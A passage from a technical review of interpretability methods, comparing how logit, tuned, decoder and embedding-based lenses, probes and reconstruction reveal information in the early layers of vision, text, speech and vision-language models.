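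To remove the patterns, they took many random crops of the same photograph. The content moves with the crop while the position pattern stays fixed to the grid, so a model fitted to all the crops can separate the two. They then trained one extra transformer block to predict the cleaned vectors directly. In a test that uses the length of DINOv2's vectors to find objects without labels, the success rate on VOC2007 photographs rose from 30.8% to 58.0%.

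Newer models still have the problem. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to predict a patch's coordinates from the final features of several models. It used microscope images of uniform materials, which have no real top or bottom. The score R² is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

| Model | R² for position |
|---|---|
| DINOv3-S+ | 0.97 |
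| DINOv2-S | 0.86 |
| DINOv2-S with the denoiser of Yang and colleagues | 0.80 |
| CLIP-B | 0.12 |
| ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels | 0.07 |

The denoiser evidently removes only part of the signal. Pawlowsky and colleagues reduced R² to about zero by fine-tuning DINOv2 with a different position encoding, one that only makes distant patches attend to each other less.

DINOv3's high score is surprising because the model adds no position embedding to its tokens. It uses rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every attention block by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found that DINOv3 matches patches on the left of one photograph with patches on the left of an unrelated one. They passed an image of noise through the model and found the main directions in which the resulting tokens varied. Removing those directions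 from the tokens of real photographs improved the matching. *DINO-KNN* (2026) still applies this correction.

How much this affects early layers depends on the position encoding. A model that adds position at the input has a strong position signal from the start, and Yang and colleagues saw smooth patterns in DINOv2's early layers that could be mistaken for lighting or background. Consistent with this, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* reports that position was almost perfectly readable in the early layers of two 12-layer models, DINOv2-B and a supervised ViT-B/16. In DINOv3, Pawlowsky and colleagues found that individual entries of the vectors became more positional with depth. *AutoRASOR* (2026) also reports a weaker position bias in the earlier layers it examined, although the earliest was layer 5 of 12.

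*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports that DINOv2 encodes position in many dimensions in its early layers, enough to identify each location precisely, but in only about two in its last layers, much like a pair of coordinates.

### Present, organised and used

Mannes and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can contain information without organising it usefully. They shuffled the position embeddings of a supervised ViT-B/16, giving each place in the grid a vector meant for another. The probe still identified the exact position 100% of the time after layer 2 of 12, because every place still had its own fixed vector. But neighbouring patches no longer had similar vectors, and the correlation between how close two patches are and how similar their tokens are fell from 0.76 to 0.01.

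Reconstruction is just as insensitive to how a layer organises information. A decoder could reconstruct the image perfectly from the raw pixels, or from any rotation of them that it can undo. A near-perfect reconstruction from layer 2 therefore shows that the layer still contains the information in the photograph, but not whether it has begun to separate edges from textures or a dog from a lawn.

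Mannes and colleagues tested whether the model uses the position information that early layers retain by changing it. With an SAE, they found about 20 features after layer 2 that each respond to certain rows or columns, similar to the position detectors that human raters had identified. They exchanged these features between patches of the same image, so that each patch carried another patch's position information. In three ViT-B models, this lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than exchanging the features with those of the same patch in a different image, which lowered it by at most 0.7 points. The classifier therefore depends on the position information in these features.

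With the features set to zero and everything else in the vectors unchanged, probes could still read the exact position of 57% to 93% of patches, depending on the model. But the classifier could not use this remaining position information to make up for the loss, and its accuracy stayed 16 to 22 points below normal. A probe for edges or distance could likewise succeed on information that plays no part in the prediction.

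### Which explanations survive

Probes can read position and boundaries by layer 3 of 12, and decoders recover the photograph more accurately from early layers than from late ones. This evidence rules out the first explanation for a blank picture, that early layers lack information about colour, edges, position and fine detail. If a lens shows nothing at all at these layers, it is failing to show information that is present.

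The network computes each layer from the tokens of the layer before, so the tokens of layer 3 together must contain the information the last layer uses to recognise a toucan. But the first layers don't yet represent the class in a form that a linear probe can read, even though the probe can use any direction. Correcting a lens for rotated directions therefore can't produce good class maps from a layer where the best linear probe fails, because a linear translation followed by the output head is little more than a linear probe, apart from the layer norm.

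The other two explanations remain possible. Early layers contain much information that the output head cannot decode, and much of what probes find there, such as a row number or the presence of a boundary, does not correspond to any object class.

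## The same test on text and speech models

If early image layers look blank mainly because of the tools, similar tools should also struggle with the early layers of text and speech models. Takatsuki and colleagues instead attribute the late appearance of their pictures (around layer 30 of 48, compared with layer 0 for text) to the nature of images and text. But the text result comes from Toker and colleagues, whose findings are less clear-cut.

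### Pictures from text encoders

Toker and colleagues studied two image generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the text half of a CLIP model, which has 24 layers. Deep Floyd uses the language model T5-XXL, which they count as having 25. T5-XXL has 24 blocks, so the extra layer is probably the word embeddings that enter the first block. If so, "layer 0" is the prompt before any processing.

For the pictures from every fourth layer, human annotators and the model GPT-4V answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a dog or whether the dog was red. These are the layers of T5-XXL at which correct pictures emerged:

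| Prompt | Layers | Share of the 24 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One object ("a dog") | 4–16 | 17–67% |
| One object with a colour ("a red dog") | 16–20 | 67–83% |
| Two objects with colours ("a red dog and a white cat") | 20–24 | 83–100% |

Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the top layers. For rare animals, T5-XXL's pictures showed first some animal, then a mammal, and then the right species. Celebrities' faces became recognisable only in the final layers.

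Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts", where the things in the prompt are present but not yet related to each other. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. A picture of a cake from an early layer is modest evidence of processing, because the word "cake" was in the prompt.

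### Is text readable from layer 0?

Takatsuki and colleagues found the change about 65% of the way through the encoder. This is near the upper end of the range for single objects in T5-XXL, and earlier than the range for any prompt with a colour. Common animals appeared a third of the way through, much sooner than the photographs. So there may well be a difference, but it is smaller than "layer 0 against layer 30" suggests.

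None of the ranges that Toker and colleagues give starts at layer 0. For CLIP's text encoder, they mention "the first layer with a meaningful image", which implies that earlier layers had none. "Meaningful" may only require a picture of something, since colours from the prompt often appeared early in T5-XXL. But that would be a more lenient standard than the one for photographs, where the picture had to resemble the input.

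The two experiments also differ in much more than modality:

| | Text experiment | Image experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | CLIP text encoder (24 layers) and T5-XXL | CLIP image encoder (48 layers) |
| Training objective | matching captions to images (CLIP), language modelling (T5) | matching images to captions |
| Generator | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Deep Floyd | Kandinsky 2.2 |
| Generator's input | the vectors of all tokens | one embedding, made from the class token |
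| Test | questions about objects and colours | resemblance to eight photographs, judged by eye |

Some of these differences matter even when both encoders process text. When a prompt contained two nouns, the one higher in the sentence's grammatical structure tended to appear first with T5-XXL, regardless of word order, while with CLIP it was usually the noun mentioned first. Toker and colleagues suspect that the training objective is partly responsible.

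Early layers of text encoders may also give pictures because the vectors change direction early. The appendix to *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026), a paper on making generated pictures match their prompts better, compares each layer of Stable Diffusion 2.1's text encoder with the last one. For a prompt about planet Earth, the cosine similarity to the last layer rose quickly within the first few layers and then levelled off. A generator trained on the last layer should work well with such vectors. This is only one prompt, but it offers an explanation that doesn't depend on how much processing an early layer has done.

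A fairer comparison is possible with existing models. The CLIP model in Kandinsky 2.2 has a text encoder that, like its image encoder, produces a single embedding. One could take that embedding from each text layer, give it to the same generator, and compare the results with those for photographs. The final text embedding gives worse pictures than the final image embedding, so each encoder would need to be measured against its own last layer. No such experiment seems to have been published.

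### Early layers of language models

For language models that predict the next word, the logit lens can replace the image generator. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist describes how the guesses typically progress through GPT-2's 48 layers, from nonsense in some very early layers to shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, and then to better ones. After "an aut", for instance, the guess at an earlier layer was "oreceptor", while the model's final output was "oregressive". The very early guesses sometimes looked like what usually follows the current word, but just as often they were "weird nonsense" such as "Garland". *PatchLens* still describes early readings as often superficial or apparently unrelated.

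GPT-2 uses the same matrix W to turn words into vectors and vectors into words, so applying the lens before the first layer approximately returns the input word. After that layer, the input word almost never ranks first, though it often ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257.

Belrose and colleagues found different behaviour in two other language models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the logit lens often returns the input word in more than half of the layers. The lens is supposed to show a prediction, so if it returns "cat" at layer 3 when the input word was "cat", the output is readable but doesn't show what the model predicts.

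Their alternative, the tuned lens, starts from what the logit lens leaves out. If F_k(h_k) is what layer k adds to the residual stream, the model's actual output from layer l onwards is

logits = LayerNorm( h_l + Σ F_k(h_k) ) · W, with the sum running over all the remaining layers

The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. This is a strange assumption if the later layers add something similar for every input, because the model may rely on that constant part. The tuned lens replaces the missing layers with a matrix A_l and a vector b_l, which together form the "translator" for layer l:

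TunedLens_l(h_l) = LayerNorm( A_l h_l + b_l ) · W

The vector b_l replaces what the later layers would add on average, and A_l corrects for features that change direction between layers. The translator is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the true next word, so training does not reward it for finding information that the model would not use for its prediction.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens is so biased towards some words that its average probabilities are 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own in most layers. For comparison, a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens is much less biased, and its predictions are better throughout. A translator trained on one layer also works fairly well on neighbouring layers, but tends to do worse where the layers' statistics differ more, as one would expect if the directions change gradually.

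The words decoded from an early layer may be plausible even when the model has done very little processing. Before the first block, a token's vector identifies only the word and perhaps its position, so the best possible translator could only predict what usually follows that word, as a table of word pairs would. For example, it could predict "States" after "United".

A more recent lens gives a less flattering picture of early text layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to a layer's vector affects the final vectors at the same position and all later ones. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix per layer:

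J_l = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ], for t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies the layer's vector by J_l and then applies the model's output head. This gives the words that the vector makes the model more likely to output, now or later, averaged over many contexts. Early layers are hard to read in text models too, at least with this lens. Although J_l corrects for changes between layers, the readings are noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

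An unreadable layer can still be essential. When Belrose and colleagues removed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn, only removing the first seriously damaged the model.

### Words have names and patches don't

Text has one advantage over images, because its possible input tokens can all be listed. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them, each a word or part of one, and a lookup table can identify each from its vector. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible patches has 1,850 digits, which is too many to list. Most of these patches also have no name.

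Failures therefore look different in text and vision models. If a layer has barely changed its input, a text lens may return the input word, which anyone can read. A vision transformer's class head can't do the equivalent, which is to return the patch's pixels, but pixel decoders do this well for early layers. If returning the input word makes a text layer readable, early image layers are readable too.

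Speech is a good test of this explanation because it carries words, but a fraction of a second of sound, like a patch of pixels, has no name. If the difference between text and images depends on whether the input has names, the early layers of speech models should look blank too.

### One method on text and speech encoders

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, used the same method on both. They studied encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder then writes the output one token at a time. Their lens gives the decoder the vectors from encoder layer i instead of the last layer, after the usual final normalisation f:

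DecoderLens(w, i) = Dec( f( Enc(w)_i ) )

This test works like the Diffusion Lens, but with a text decoder instead of the image generator. The table shows one example each from two of the models, both of which have 24 encoder layers. Flan-T5-xl answers a written question about the capital of Colombia, and Whisper-medium transcribes a spoken sentence about turning off gadgets.

| Encoder layer | Flan-T5-xl (text) | Whisper-medium (speech) |
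|---|---|---|
| 3 | repeats the question | nothing |
| 8 | repeats the question | "of the world" |
| 12 | the correct answer, in a full sentence | an unrelated sentence |
| 16 | "Colombians are a very friendly people." | the transcription, with one mistake |
| 24 | "bogota" | the correct transcription |

In the early layers, the test produces an echo of the input for the text model and nothing for the speech model, as one would expect if names matter. The speech result held for most recordings across nine languages. But the two models also do different tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input.

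Not every text model echoes its input either. From the output of the first of its 12 layers, a translation model turned an English sentence about a shopping channel into a fluent French sentence that mentioned television but was otherwise unrelated. Langedijk and colleagues also trained a small model with six encoder layers to find values that make a logical formula true. Answers decoded from its first two layers were no better than random guesses, though nearly all the wrong ones had the right format. The decoder produced correctly formatted answers even from random noise, so a well-formed output isn't evidence of what the layer holds.

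### The same speech encoder with two decoders

*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) tests the decoder's influence more cleanly. It applies a very similar method to Whisper-large-v3, whose encoder has 32 layers, and to Qwen2-Audio, which connects a frozen copy of that encoder to a different decoder, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The tests used 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese.

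Whisper's own decoder mostly produced empty strings or stray punctuation from layers 0 to 22. From about layer 20, it sometimes began correctly and then continued with words that were not in the recording. At layer 26, a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Many outputs then repeated endlessly, and only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcriptions.

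Qwen2-Audio's decoder gave confident but wrong sentences for early layers. "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at least once for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever the language. This sentence probably comes from a dataset of acted emotions that the model memorised in training. Transcriptions became reliable in the last five layers, slightly earlier than with Whisper's decoder.

The encoder is the same, so the difference between an empty transcript and a stock sentence must come from the decoders. An empty transcript is the right output for a silent recording, so Whisper's decoder may produce one by default when it can't use its input, much as an image generator produces default pictures.

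The early layers behind those empty strings do contain information about the recording. Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish four English accents, and at layer 5 of 32 the probes were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Other properties were barely readable at layer 0. For example, a probe for the speaker's gender was right 55.5% of the time there, close to chance, and 94.6% of the time at layer 25. Vision transformers show both patterns too.

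The results also vary a lot within speech. Whisper-medium began to give good transcriptions at about layer 15 of 24, or 63% of the way through, while Whisper-large-v3 did so only at layer 31 of 32, or 97%. This gap within one model family is as large as many of the differences that people might attribute to modality.

### Speech and text in one network

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it studies language models that use a single network to continue either speech or text. A separate model first converts the sound into discrete units, which are included in the vocabulary alongside words. The logit lens can therefore return a word or a speech unit from any layer, for either kind of input.

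For spoken input, they added up the probability the lens gave to all speech units and, separately, to all text tokens. In a 28-layer model based on Llama 3.2, speech units dominated in layers 0 to 2 and text tokens in layers 3 to 25. Speech units dominated again at the end, where the model has to produce speech. For written input, text tokens dominated throughout.

So in the first layers, the lens tends to return items from the input's vocabulary for both text and speech. People can read the text items because they are words, but the speech items are codes such as "Hu14", which mean nothing to a person.

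Sternberg and colleagues also checked whether the text tokens in the middle layers matched the spoken words. They counted a word as recovered if it reached the lens's top ten at any layer and at any point while the speaker was saying it. This is generous, but control words of similar frequency scored far lower. Training turned out to matter enormously:

| Training of the Llama-based model | Spoken words recovered |
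|---|---|
| Pretrained on text, then speech and text, with a third of the data mixing both in one sentence | 48.8% |
| The same, with five sixths mixed | 2.7% |
| Pretrained on text, then speech and text, never mixed | 3.8% |
| No pretraining, with a third mixed | 2.2% |

All four models process speech and have the same architecture, but the logit lens finds the words in only one. How well the lens can read a modality therefore depends heavily on what training encouraged the model to do with it. A low score also doesn't prove that the words are absent. In the officially released version of the first model, a linear probe recovered more than 80% of the words, compared with 62% for the logit lens.

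In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to the audio tokens of Qwen3-Omni, whose language model has 48 layers, while the model answered multiple-choice questions about recordings. A word that the lens returns might come from the sound or just from the kind of words the model tends to favour. To separate the two, they kept the text identical and replaced the recording with a different one or with silence, a control that other lens studies could use.

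The lens showed no effect of the sound at the input. The effect became significant about 12% of the way through the model, around layer 6, and was clearest between 35% and 80%. Even in those middle layers, only 4% to 30% of the audio positions carried the relevant concept, and a random position often gave noise. Fan and colleagues draw their conclusions from the middle layers because they consider early logit-lens readings unreliable. A separate audio encoder also processes the sound before it reaches layer 0, so the early layers of the language model are not the early stages of sound processing. The same problem arises with image tokens inside language models.

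None of these experiments changes only the modality. The study by Sternberg and colleagues comes closest, but its speech units come from a model that has already processed the sound, and the network learned text first. A proper comparison would train the same architecture from scratch on each kind of input, with the same objective, and then train a decoder of the same size on every layer. It would also test every decoder on the same task, such as identifying the object that a caption, recording or photograph is about. Until someone does this, the claim that early layers are readable for text but not for images rests on comparisons between particular encoders and decoders.

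## Image tokens in the early layers of language models

A vision-language model processes pictures and words in the same layers, which removes some of the differences that make separate encoders hard to compare. The model has three parts. A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the picture into one vector per patch. A projector, often a small network of two or three layers, converts each of these vectors to the length that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted vectors, called image tokens, in one sequence with the text:

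input = [ P(v_1), …, P(v_N), e_1, …, e_T ]

P is the projector, v_i is the encoder's vector for patch i, and e_t is the embedding of text token t. Training only the projector on captioned pictures can be enough for the model to describe images, even if its language model was trained only on text. Image tokens must therefore arrive in a form that a text model can use. Still, the logit lens mostly fails to turn them into sensible words in the early layers.

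### Two senses of "early layer"

Image tokens enter the language model at layer 0, before its first block. They have already passed through a complete vision encoder, so if a lens returns "dog" at layer 1 of the language model, we learn nothing about layer 1 of the vision transformer.

In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the layer of the vision encoder instead. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which combines a 24-layer CLIP encoder with a 32-layer language model. They removed every encoder layer after a chosen one, sent that layer's output through the usual projector, and applied the logit lens at layer 25 of the language model. For the first encoder layers, the logit lens produced mostly punctuation or blanks. Across 50 photographs, words for attributes, such as "fur" or "yellow", became more common from encoder layer 5 and peaked at around layer 15, then object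 names such as "bear" replaced them.

The punctuation may come from the projector, which was trained on the encoder's final output. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that the projector should also be able to handle early layers, because the final output is a sum that includes the output of every earlier layer. But in training the projector, like an output head, only received the complete sum. Their layer numbers are therefore best treated as upper limits, since attributes and objects may become available earlier.

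A blank lens reading is easier to interpret inside the language model. The image tokens are normally the model's only source of information about the picture, so if the model correctly mentions a clock tower, the tokens at layer 0 must together contain information about it, even if a lens shows nothing.

### Looking up an image token among words in context

The logit lens compares an image token with the directions that the model uses to output words. A similar tool, EmbeddingLens, compares it with the input embeddings, the vectors with which words enter the model. Both have one fixed vector per vocabulary entry. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, who developed *LatentLens*, chose a different comparison: the vectors that words have inside the model, after its layers have taken the preceding words into account. The method has three steps:

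1. Run about three million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of labelled image regions, through the language model. Store the vectors of their words at eight layers, with at most 20 vectors per vocabulary entry at each layer.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between an image token and every stored vector, whichever layer the two come from.
3. Return the five closest words, together with the descriptions they appeared in.

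For a patch of a church tower, the result was "clocks", from a description of a large tower with clocks.

Krojer and colleagues trained nine models, pairing each of three frozen language models with each of three frozen vision encoders, and added six published ones. To score the readings, they gave GPT-5 the picture with the patch marked, along with the five words but not their descriptions. They counted a token as interpretable if at least one word fitted.

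| Lens | What it compares an image token with | Tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | output directions of the vocabulary | 24% |
| EmbeddingLens | input embeddings of the vocabulary | 32% |
| LatentLens | stored vectors of words in context | 68% |

These are averages over the 15 models and all the layers tested. In almost all of the nine trained models, LatentLens stayed between 60% and 85% at every layer, including layer 0.

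The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens. In the model that combined OLMo-7B with CLIP, for example, the average was 34.3% with the logit lens and 25.2% with the tuned lens. The model's "prediction" at an image token is a poor target for a translator because the training loss is computed only on the caption. The patch tokens of a classifier have a similar problem.

The judge agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is substantial agreement, but the annotators were the researchers themselves, with an average of 1.8 per case. The standard for accepting a reading was also generous. Of the accepted readings, 65% named something visible in the patch, 19% named a related idea, and 16% named something elsewhere in the picture.

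### A resemblance to the middle layers of text

Because LatentLens compares vectors across layers, it also shows which text layer an image token resembles. For image tokens at layer 0, the closest stored vectors mostly came from middle layers, such as layer 8 for OLMo-7B with the SigLIP encoder. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and they also saw it in all six published models.

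The likely reason is that the vision encoder has already combined each patch with its surroundings, while a word needs several layers of the language model to take in its context. In the nine trained models, the cosine similarity between a text token's vector and its initial vector was often below 0.4 by layer 4, while for image tokens it often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. EmbeddingLens therefore compares processed image tokens with unprocessed words, which may be why it does so much worse.

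In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by changing the model. They found that image tokens could skip the shallow layers and enter at a middle layer. Performance on most standard tasks barely changed even when they bypassed both the feed-forward blocks for image tokens and the attention between those tokens. Only a few tasks that depend heavily on vision benefited from this processing. So the early layers of a language model do little to image tokens, and what a lens shows at layer 2 comes mostly from the vision encoder and the projector.

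### Neighbours that are close to everything

LatentLens always returns a result, because some stored vector is always the closest. Hubs are one source of false readings. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, a 2025 paper on matching images with text, defines hubs as the small share of items that are nearest neighbours of a great many queries. Items near the centre of a dataset tend to become hubs because they are fairly close to everything else.

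A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how this works. The image tokens are (10, 1) for a dog and (10, −1) for a cat, where the 10 is common to all image tokens and only the second number depends on the picture. The stored words are "dog" (2, 2), "cat" (2, −2) and "the" (5, 0). The dog token has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with "dog" and 0.995 with "the". The cat token is also closest to "the", so the lens returns "the" for both pictures. Subtracting the average image token from each image token and the average word vector from each word vector changes the dog token to (0, 1) and "dog" to (−1, 2). The dog token's similarity is then 0.89 with "dog" and 0 with "the".

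Krojer and colleagues reported in November 2026 that hubs had caused the lowest scores in their study. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, a few stored vectors had become the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, regardless of the picture. The correction replaces every entry x of a vector by

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

with separate statistics for image tokens and words. After this, between about 50% and 80% of tokens were interpretable at every layer of the three models.

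In these models the hubs lowered the score, but a hub could raise it if it were a word that suits many patches, such as "background". Hubs might also affect the Mid-Layer Leap. For Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the closest vectors came from layer 16 whatever layer the image token came from, and a few hubs at layer 16 would produce the same pattern. That comparison would be worth repeating with corrected vectors.

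Two further experiments by Krojer and colleagues indicate how often the judge accepts a reading that means little. After only 100 steps of training the projector, about 12% of tokens counted as interpretable, which they consider close to random. They also trained a model only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of a picture. About 38% of its tokens counted as interpretable, compared with 72% for the same model trained on captions, and the accepted words were a few generic ones such as "upper" and "outside". So part of the 68% is probably words that would fit almost any photograph. The second experiment also shows how much readability depends on training. The model needed information about an object to locate it, but its image tokens did not resemble the object's name.

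Fan, Tong and colleagues found that about 40% of image tokens are nearly the same for every picture. Some of these, called sinks, receive a lot of attention, while "dead" tokens receive little, and removing both kinds did not reduce performance. These tokens could serve as a better control, because a trustworthy lens should show nothing specific to the picture in them. With LatentLens, 55% to 62% of tokens were interpretable in Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. That is close to the 60% or so that vary between pictures, but nobody seems to have checked whether they are the same tokens.

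### Drawing a picture that matches a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, started from a word instead of an image. They took the word's vector at a chosen layer and searched for an image whose tokens matched it at that layer. This method doesn't require a corpus of descriptions, and nobody has to decide whether a list of words fits a patch.

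They adapted activation maximisation, with a word's vector as the target in place of a unit. If a(w) is the vector of word w and p_i is the image token of patch i, they searched for the image that maximises

cos( Σ α_i (p_i − b_image), a(w) − b_text )

Here b_text is the average vector of 100 unrelated words, and b_image is the average token of a plain grey picture. Subtracting them removes what all words or all image tokens have in common, much like the correction for hubs. The weights α_i favour patches that already resemble the word and, at first, those near the centre. To discourage meaningless noise patterns, Wybitul and colleagues built the image from layers of different resolutions and kept shifting it and adding noise during the search. Finally, they asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the search, what the image showed.

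The experiment covered over 100 concepts at seven of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It failed on famous people and nationalities at every layer tested.

These rates depend on a hint in the question, which named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?". Without the hint, only animals did well, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5. Objects reached 25% and activities 15% at layer 1, and seasons were almost never recognised. Wybitul and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain the results with hints, since most categories have dozens of possible answers. This is convincing for animals. But there are only four seasons, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time, and the 70% comes from only four concepts.

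Some of the images contained the written word instead of a picture of the thing. An image of the written word "dog" still matches the word "dog", but this is different from matching the word to what a dog looks like. Wybitul and colleagues did not count how often this happened.

In layers 15 and 20, recognition fell to almost nothing, and it recovered only partly in layers 25 and 30. These results are a lower bound on how well words and images match there, because the search can miss a suitable image and the rules against noise may exclude one.

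There is also direct evidence that the drop comes from the method. Wybitul and colleagues compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. When they averaged all the patches of each image, both words were closer to the noise than to either fruit in the middle layers of Gemma. But when they used only the best-matching patch of each photograph, the right fruit matched best at every layer. Averaging evidently hides a match that individual patches still have. Another model, InternVL 3 8B, showed no such drop.

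The fruit test also makes the result at layer 1 more believable. An optimised image may match a word's vector in a way that no real photograph does, but in this test ordinary photographs also matched the right word in the early layers.

### Evidence for middle and late layers

Earlier studies found the match between images and words in the middle and late layers. Neo and colleagues used the logit lens, while Venhoff and colleagues measured how well sparse autoencoders trained on text could reconstruct image tokens. Wybitul and colleagues object that the logit lens favours late layers because it relies on the model's output directions. Three papers from late 2026 clarify how much of the earlier result depends on the method.

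Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, also used the logit lens, but they scored each image token by how the correct word ranked against its alternatives. For a token on a yellow car, the score was the share of other colour words that ranked below "yellow". If "yellow" ranked 3,000th in the whole vocabulary and every other colour ranked lower, the token would get a perfect score, even though its top five words would look like nonsense. They then trained a small classifier on these scores to detect whether the tokens carried the right colour, material, shape or object.

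The evidence generally became stronger towards the upper layers, but there was no layer at which everything became readable. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, evidence for materials was already strong in early layers, while evidence for colours and objects rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, evidence for objects grew more gradually. It would therefore be misleading to give a single depth at which "meaning" appears, even for one model and one lens.

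In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) collected the image tokens of 740 photographs at each layer and used independent component analysis to find directions along which the tokens vary as independently as possible. They used no words to find these directions and compared them with labels only afterwards. They counted a direction as object-selective if most of its 100 strongest tokens lay on the same kind of object, such as a zebra.

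Object-selective directions were common in the shallow layers of all three models tested: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. They became rarer towards the middle layers. In the deeper layers, they became more common again in LLaVA and Gemma, but in Qwen directions for position became much more common instead. Wybitul and colleagues also saw a dip in Gemma 3 4B, using an unrelated method. Kitano and colleagues suggest that object information may be spread over more directions in the middle layers rather than lost.

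The count of object-selective directions may be somewhat inflated. With 740 directions for 740 photographs, a direction could respond to a single photograph, and a large object in it, such as a zebra, might supply most of that direction's 100 strongest tokens. This is less likely to explain the trends in Qwen, which persisted with only 74 directions.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, studied when a vision-language model uses its image tokens. In PaliGemma-3B, whose language model has 18 layers, image tokens changed little from one layer to the next until about layer 11. The researchers copied the tokens of layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 and measured the change in output probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. It averaged 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. They conclude that the early layers process the text and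 leave the image tokens almost unaltered until the last layers retrieve them.

But the output would also stay the same if the text tokens had already retrieved the relevant image information by layer 15, since the image tokens' contents would then hardly matter. Copying the early image tokens into the middle layers changed the output more, by 0.89 on average, which may mean that much of the retrieval happens there. Copying in tokens from a different picture, layer by layer, would help settle this. The experiments also used only 100 to 200 samples, as Shanbhag and colleagues acknowledge.

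Together, these results indicate that image tokens already represent objects and attributes when they enter the language model. When the tokens can be read only in later layers, this is often because that is where they turn towards the output directions.

### Does a more flexible lens find meaning or supply it?

A lens with more freedom will find more words, but some of them may come from the lens rather than the image tokens. One source of freedom is the list of possible answers. LatentLens chooses from about 2.5 million vectors across its eight stored layers, all taken from descriptions of pictures, so it may find a plausible phrase by luck. The size of the list matters little, since 1% of the corpus gave an average of 67%, compared with 72% for all of it. The 12% after 100 training steps is better evidence, because the list and the judge were the same and only the image tokens differed.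 Most of the readings must therefore depend on the tokens.

The details of these descriptions are less reliable. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the same model with a different random seed, on average only 2.5 of the five nearest words for a patch stayed the same, though the new ones were closely related. In a description such as "stone tower with gold clocks", the words "stone" and "gold" also come with the phrase and may not match the image. In a sample of 50 readings, the researchers found that the surrounding words improved the interpretation in 64% of cases and misled in 8%.

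The other source of freedom is computation. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) passes a single image token through all the remaining layers of the language model but blocks its attention to every other token. The token attends only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1, so the remaining layers can't add information from the rest of the picture or the question.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, this put the right concept among the top ten words in 54.7% of cases, averaged over layers and five kinds of concept, compared with 25.1% for the next-best method. On average, the concept first appeared 31% of the way through the model instead of 56%.

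Even with attention blocked, later layers can add information to a token. Suppose a token at layer 10 represents black and white stripes on an animal, and a feed-forward block at layer 20 maps this combination to "zebra". iLens would then return "zebra" at layer 10, although the model has not yet computed it there. Banayeeanzade and colleagues rightly describe the result as what is recoverable from the token.

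### The missing causal test

Even when a reading of an image token is correct, the information it describes may not affect the model's answer. When a reviewer asked Krojer and colleagues how they knew that their readings influenced the model's behaviour, they answered, "The short answer is: we don't." They had tried setting 30% of the image tokens to zero, either interpretable or uninterpretable ones, to see which removal damaged the captions more. They left the results out because some models behaved very strangely.

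*MicroLens* (2026) shows why this matters with an example from text models. While a model answered a question about Dallas, a lens could read "Texas" at the word "Dallas" from layer 7. Swapping "Texas" for another state there redirected the answer 92% to 98% of the time. The lens could read "Texas" just as well at the last token of the question, but past a certain layer, swapping it there almost never changed the answer.

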